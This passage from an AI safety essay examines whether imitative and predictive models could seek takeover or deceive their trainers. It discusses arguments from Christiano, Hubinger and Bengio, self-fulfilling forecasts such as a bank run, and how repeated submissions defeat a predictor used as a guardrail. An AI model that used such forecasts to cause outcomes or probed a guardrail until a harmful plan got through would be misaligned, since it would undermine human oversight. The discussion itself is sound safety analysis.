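- David Krueger suggested that "achieve X in the best way" may be a simpler rule than "achieve X as a person would". Cohen and Hutter reply that the model has to fit all its data, and that even very careful human work looks nothing like taking over the world to make sure of success.
- Branwen wrote a story in which a model comes to treat its own output as the story of an AI takeover and continues it. Cohen and Hutter reply that human authors don't know how to take over the world, so an imitation of their stories won't contain a plan that works.
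- Paul Christiano described a stranger possibility. A predictor might consider the hypothesis that intelligent beings in some other universe are generating its data and will insert a well-timed false answer to gain influence here. Cohen and Hutter reply that a hypothesis without the beings explains the same data more simply.

Some of these disputes remain open. Christiano thinks his argument may be correct, and he and Cohen have debated how much probability a predictor would assign to the beings. On deceptive alignment, Hubinger holds that the 2019 argument applies to any kind of machine learning, while Cohen and Hutter say that its examples cover only certain reward-trained agents. They also concede that their argument that training would gradually remove the deceptive part depends on the network's design and isn't decisive.

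A critic could add that human text now describes how developers train language models, so a model can learn that training changes parameters and that deployment comes later. Cohen and Hutter would answer that knowing this is different from using it to choose outputs. That seems right, but experiments on real models would be better evidence than either argument.

### When the imitator surpasses people

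Cohen and Hutter rely on the facts that people have never managed to take control of the world and that hardly any of them would want everyone dead. The first fact is weaker evidence about a model that surpasses its demonstrators, but the fact about human motives may still apply.

At low temperature, the ChessFormer trained on the weakest players plays so much better than they do that an opponent could notice the difference. It is stronger because it drops their rarer moves. If the same held for motives, a low temperature would make rare destructive behaviour even rarer. Combining expertise is more worrying, because a model that has learned from many specialists might carry out plans that no single person could.

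The number of runs also matters, as the 2025 Scientist AI paper's warning about parallel copies suggests. Suppose one person in 10,000 would abuse a certain opportunity. A model that perfectly imitates a different randomly chosen person in each run would abuse it about 100 times in a million runs, even though every run is a faithful imitation.

The argument is strongest for a model used as a plain imitator. Developers who want superhuman performance usually lower the temperature, ask for outputs associated with success, or add reward training, and each of these changes moves the model away from the behaviour that is safe according to the argument. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which they consider a serious danger. Many current language models have had some reward training, so the argument doesn't fully apply to them.

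The argument that a model is safe because it imitates people and so shares their motives doesn't apply to AlphaFold or GraphCast, which don't imitate people. To the extent that AlphaFold is safe, it is because it only outputs protein structures.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A model with no goals can still have a large effect on the world if people react to its predictions. Suppose a widely trusted model publishes the chance that a shaky bank will fail this month. If the figure is below 50%, depositors stay calm and the bank has a 10% chance of failing. If it is 50% or more, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the bank has a 99% chance of failing.

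Both 10% and 99% are accurate forecasts, because each comes true at the stated rate once the model has published it. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't tell the model which to publish. The expected prediction loss, measured as for language models, is

$$-0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

for the calm forecast. For the forecast that ruins the bank, it is only about 0.08 bits, because the result is almost certain. If developers rewarded the model for the accuracy of its published forecasts, training would favour the forecast that causes the failure.

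Supervised prediction doesn't reward a model for causing the events it predicts, because a model can't lower its loss on past bank failures by causing a new one. That reward can return if developers compare several models by their live accuracy and keep the best, so consequence-invariance forbids this. Even without such selection, ordinary training doesn't make the model publish a forecast of 10% rather than 99%.

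Bengio and colleagues handle this by treating publication as an action whose effects the model predicts. Suppose the model predicts a 10% chance of an event if a 10% forecast is published, but a 99% chance if a 50% forecast is published. The 10% forecast would then be accurate and the 50% forecast would not. Separate code looks for forecasts that would remain accurate after publication and chooses among them by written rules, such as preferring the safer one. Sometimes there are none. If drivers avoid a road whenever an app predicts a traffic jam there, and crowd onto it whenever the app predicts clear roads, every confident forecast is wrong. The code then picks the forecast that comes closest to being accurate. Either way, a forecast has to be chosen partly for its effects, and this design makes that choice in code that people can check.

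A weather forecast doesn't change the storm, and AlphaFold's predictions don't change how proteins fold. But a forecast that a hurricane will kill 500 people may lead to an evacuation that saves most of them. Economic and political forecasts can also change outcomes by affecting what people buy, whom they fund and whether they vote. The success of weather models is therefore no evidence that an equally accurate predictor of markets or elections would be harmless.

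### From narrow predictors to planning research or business

A general system that plans a research programme or runs a business faces harder conditions than AlphaFold or GraphCast did. For those systems, people had already chosen the question, recorded many thousands of answers and agreed on how to measure error. A company's records contain few decisions like the next one, and they show only the results of the options it chose. Successful firms may also have been lucky, as in Paster and colleagues' gambling example, so copying them can be a mistake even when the system correctly predicts what they did.

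Prediction errors matter more when a program uses predictions to search for good plans. Suppose it considers 1,000 business plans that would all break even, and the predictor's errors have a standard deviation of £10 million. The best-looking plan will on average appear to earn about £32 million, entirely because of prediction error. A chess program is much less affected because it chooses among about 30 moves and learned from billions of labels. If some plans could do harm, the search also favours those whose dangers the predictor has missed.

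The effect also applies when an honest predictor is used as a guardrail. Suppose it fails to recognise a harmful plan 1% of the time. If an agent submits 300 versions of such a plan and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is $1-0.99^{300}$, or about 95%, even if the predictor has no hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberately misleading queries from their safety case, so a guardrail for a persistent agent would need further protection, such as a limit on the number of attempts.

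A predictor can still do much of the work in research without running the project. It could estimate how likely each of several drug candidates is to bind to a protein, and a chemist could choose which ones to make. The results would then go into the dataset for the next version. Together, the predictor and the people using it would do the kind of long-term learning that Byrnes thinks only goal-seeking systems can do, and the people would decide what to investigate. This would probably be slower than using an agent that ran its own experiments, but work on protein folding and weather forecasting hasn't tested how much slower.
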